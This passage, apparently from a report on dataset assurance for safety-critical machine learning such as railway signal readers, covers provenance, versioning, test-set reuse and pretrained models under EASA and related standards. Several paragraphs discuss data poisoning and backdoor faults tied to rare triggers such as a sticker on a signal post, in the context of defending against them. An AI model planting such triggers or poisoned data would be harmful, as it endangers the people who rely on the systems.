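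Deliberate corruption, or poisoning, is harder to find than an honest mistake because the attacker tries to make the data look normal. The archive's log will record an employee altering labels, but it won't show that someone planted altered photographs on a public website before the developer downloaded them. The developer's hashes won't reveal this either, because they detect only changes made after the files are hashed. EASA treats such attacks under information security, separately from its data quality requirements.

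*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen harmful behaviour that the poisoned data alone would hardly have taught a model. A developer who combines two datasets should therefore check the combined set and test the model trained on it, rather than rely only on separate checks of each dataset. Provenance records can help the developer focus these checks on the riskiest sources, such as images from unknown contributors, and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad.

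### Datasets that grow in stages

Developers often collect data in several rounds, so they need version control long before a product enters service. The DDS requires configuration management for iterative collection because each round may produce a different model. If an engineer reports that the model failed in fog, colleagues need to know which version of the data that model was trained on.

The aviation project JARVIS, which developed digital assistants for pilots, air traffic controllers and airport staff, supports this emphasis. Its white paper on dataset creation, JARVIS (2026), draws on these three cases and covers a dataset's life from acquisition to long-term maintenance. It recommends attention to governance, version control, bias monitoring and whether data remain valid for operations. It also includes ethical compliance and storage, two tasks that developers could easily leave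 until after collection.

One of the assistants, which helps controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft, shows how the stages arise. The French aviation university ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space worked on it together. ENAC's *JARVIS (SESAR 3 Research Project)* (2024) reports that they collected data from May to July 2024 to establish an "initial dataset". Traffic in those months would differ from winter traffic, so a later developer would need to know when each item was recorded before deciding what to add.

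JARVIS provides useful but limited evidence for certification. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the project aimed for level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale (roughly, validation in a laboratory) for the pilot and controller assistants, and level 6 (roughly, demonstration in a relevant environment) for the airport assistant. The project could therefore show how to create and maintain research datasets, but not how well its methods work over decades of service or during an accident investigation.

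### What to recheck after a change

After an authority approves a system, the developer needs to know how much of the evidence remains valid when something changes. EASA sets this out for four kinds of model change.

| Change | EASA's example | Data work | Training and model tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | A function moves to another airport | Repeat, to cover differences in the ODD | Repeat most steps |
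| Function | An aircraft detector also has to detect drones | Repeat, with requirements for new conditions | Repeat |
| Development software | The developer uses a newer training framework | Reuse earlier evidence | Repeat |
| Onboard computer | The model runs on new hardware | Reuse earlier evidence | Reuse earlier evidence |

In all four cases, developers must repeat the final check of the datasets and measure the performance of the converted model on the test set. They can reuse evidence only if they kept it. EASA allows reverse engineering to fill gaps when a model moves to a higher assurance level, for example from DAL D to DAL C. Engineers can reconstruct a missing design description from code, but they can't recover an annotator's name or a recording time that nobody saved.

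A new camera is not among the four changes, but EASA allows the ODD to include sensor properties such as contrast and blur, so a developer could treat the camera as a change to the ODD. The DDS would cover a new camera more directly, through its rule on estimating the effects of equipment differences. It also recommends validating the system on data from the actual equipment.

Engineers could estimate the effect by mounting both cameras on the same train. If the model gives the same answer for both on 3,000 independent approaches, they can say with 95% confidence that the new camera changes the answer on less than 0.1% of approaches. The error rate with the new camera can't exceed the old error rate plus this share. If the old error rate was below 0.05%, also with 95% confidence, the new one is below 0.15% with at least 90% confidence. The test only compares answers, so it needs no labels,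 but using it to establish a limit as low as the old one would take at least as many approaches as a new labelled test.

The DDS makes the user of the system responsible for keeping cameras in service identical to those used for collection. This is weak by itself, because a railway would notice if a supplier delivered a different camera but might not know that a software update had changed the image compression. The developer should specify which properties must stay the same, and the camera's supplier should have to report any change to them.

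A new signal type affects old data as well as new. Suppose a railway introduces a panel with a flashing yellow lamp. Annotators may already have labelled the panel "unknown" or "yellow" in images from trials, so experts need to find and relabel those images under new instructions. The developer also has to retest the network on the familiar signals, because retraining can change every weight.

An updated model can score better overall yet misread signals that the old model read correctly. Suppose the old model misread 30 of 10,000 test images and the new one misreads 25. The new model may have corrected 23 of the old mistakes and made 18 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are red signals reported as green, the update has made the railway more dangerous. The developer can find these mistakes only by comparing the two models' stored answers image by image.

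Data gathered in service need a record of why the system saved them. If a train saves only images on which the model had low confidence, the collection will contain few high-confidence mistakes and too many difficult scenes. It may be good training data, but testing on it would give a misleading error rate. The railway could also save a random sample of approaches and set it aside for testing before the training team sees it. The same sample would help with what EASA calls model drift, in which operating conditions move away from those in the training data.

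### How a test set wears out

Because EASA requires a test after every change, developers will be tempted to use the same test set for years. They learn something about the test set from each result, even if they never see its images. For example, if two models give different answers for only one image, a difference in their scores shows which answer the test accepts. The DDS requires developers to keep the test set secret only until they have fully validated the model. A developer who then opens it can't use it for a fair test of the next update.

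The cost of reuse depends on how much the developers learn each time. Suppose they use one test set for 12 successive versions and learn only whether each passed. Since every result can influence the next version, there are up to 4,095 models (2¹² − 1) that they might end up testing. The risk that a bad model passes has to be shared among all of these. For an error-free test of a rate of 1 in 1,000, the required number of independent images is:

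n ≈ 1,000 × ln(4,095/0.05) ≈ 11,300

A single test would need about 3,000. If the test team instead reported one of ten grades after each test, the number would rise to about 28,400.

Limiting the number of uses and reporting only pass or fail would therefore make it practical to reuse a test set for modest error rates. The set would still become outdated as the railway changes its lamps, cameras and lines, so developers would have to replace some of the images regularly.

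### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them, through a "predetermined change control plan". Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates.

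For example, the maker of software that detects lung disease might plan to extend it to X-ray machines from another manufacturer. The plan would specify what images to collect from those machines and what performance the updated model must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make the change without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. It can't use the plan for other changes.

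A railway authority could use a similar arrangement for retraining a signal-reading model on more images of familiar signals. The plan might require a fresh test set, a limit on the error rate for each type of signal, and a review of every red signal that the new model misreads. Extending the model to a new signal state or to a line with different weather would still need separate approval.

Such plans weaken the argument for judging only the finished system. An authority approves a plan before the future model exists, so it can't test the model and has to judge the process for collecting data and testing updates. A protocol that promised only "representative data" would give the manufacturer too much freedom. A dataset standard would help because the plan could refer to its rules on versions, labels and test-set reuse, leaving the authority to concentrate on the thresholds.

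### Deciding when to delete data

Trains can stay in service for decades, and an investigator may need a model's data long after its developer has moved on to other work. EASA includes archiving, retrieval and a retention period in configuration management, and prEN 18284 has a clause on maintenance and retirement. A sensible minimum would be to keep every dataset for as long as any model that used it remains in service, plus the time allowed for investigations.

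The DDS requires developers to be able to restore only the data that they used for training or testing, so they could delete the rest of what the cameras record and document how they selected the data. A million images of 5 megabytes each take up 5 terabytes, which is cheap to store, but a camera that saves ten such images a second for 5,000 hours produces 900 terabytes.

Under privacy law, the railway may have to delete some platform images that show faces, and the developer then can't restore the exact dataset. Blurring faces before training avoids much of the problem, provided the model performs equally well on images from the cameras in service. Otherwise, the developer should record which images are missing and check whether the test result still holds without them.

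### Pretrained models with unseen data

All these controls assume that the developer has the data. But many developers start from a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large collection of images. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set for their own task. According to EASA, the early layers of such a network can learn general features such as edges and colours, and developers usually freeze them and retrain only the later ones. The frozen layers of the finished signal reader would then have been trained entirely on images that its developer may never have seen.

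An authority could forbid pretrained models. The DDS does not mention them, but its rule that developers must be able to restore any data used to train a model would exclude most of them if an assessor applied it strictly. A ban would ensure a complete record of the training data, but it could make the system less safe, because a model trained only on a few thousand railway images might be worse at reading signals in fog than one pretrained on general images.

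Another option is to require the supplier to give the developer its data, or to let an independent assessor inspect them in confidence. SCSC's guidance gives some support to this, because it requires developers to maintain its data safety principles through "all changes, reuse, re-deployment and re-purposing". But the supplier may not have kept the data or may not have the right to share them. Even with full access, nobody could check the labels and origins of a billion web images as thoroughly as those of 10,000 signals. Requiring a list of sources is more realistic, although it can't rule out poisoned images.

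EASA largely takes a third approach, concentrating on the data that the developer controls. It exempts the training data of ready-made models, but nearly all its objectives for collecting, labelling, preparing and checking data apply to the data used to fine-tune them for a new task. Before reusing a model, developers must also assess whether its intended behaviour, ODD, performance and documentation suit the new system.

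For data from outside sources, EASA lets developers treat a later point in the data's history as the origin, if they explain how others managed the data before then. A railway could therefore start its own records on the day it downloaded a public collection of images. This is practical, but "traceable to the origin" can then mean much less for those images than for the railway's own recordings.

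EASA also wants developers to identify and deactivate unused functions. A developer who adapts a general object-recognition model to read signals can remove its outputs for cats and cars. Removing what the network learned about them is much harder, because the same weights may help it recognise several things. The rule therefore works better for software with separate functions than for a neural network.

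Tests can make up for some of the missing records. If the developer records new test images after the supplier has released the model, the supplier can't have trained on them, which rules out that kind of leakage. But a test is unlikely to reveal a fault that an attacker has tied to a rare trigger, such as a particular sticker on a signal post. If the trigger appears by chance on one approach in 10 million, a random test of 30,000 approaches has about a 0.3% chance of including it.

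EASA's approach is reasonable for aircraft functions at DAL C and below, though its rules on pretrained models may change in the next issue of the guidance. For a SIL 4 signal reader, an assessor would have no direct evidence about the data used to train part of the network, and a test set of practical size could not compensate for this.

A dataset standard would still work for the fine-tuning and test data, where developers can follow every rule on labels, versions and access. For the original training data, it could require a statement of what the developer knows about them, a hash of the weights the supplier delivered, and test images recorded after the model's release. It should also set the assurance level above which unknown training data are unacceptable. Without that limit, a developer could comply with the standard while the data that most influence the model remained uncontrolled.
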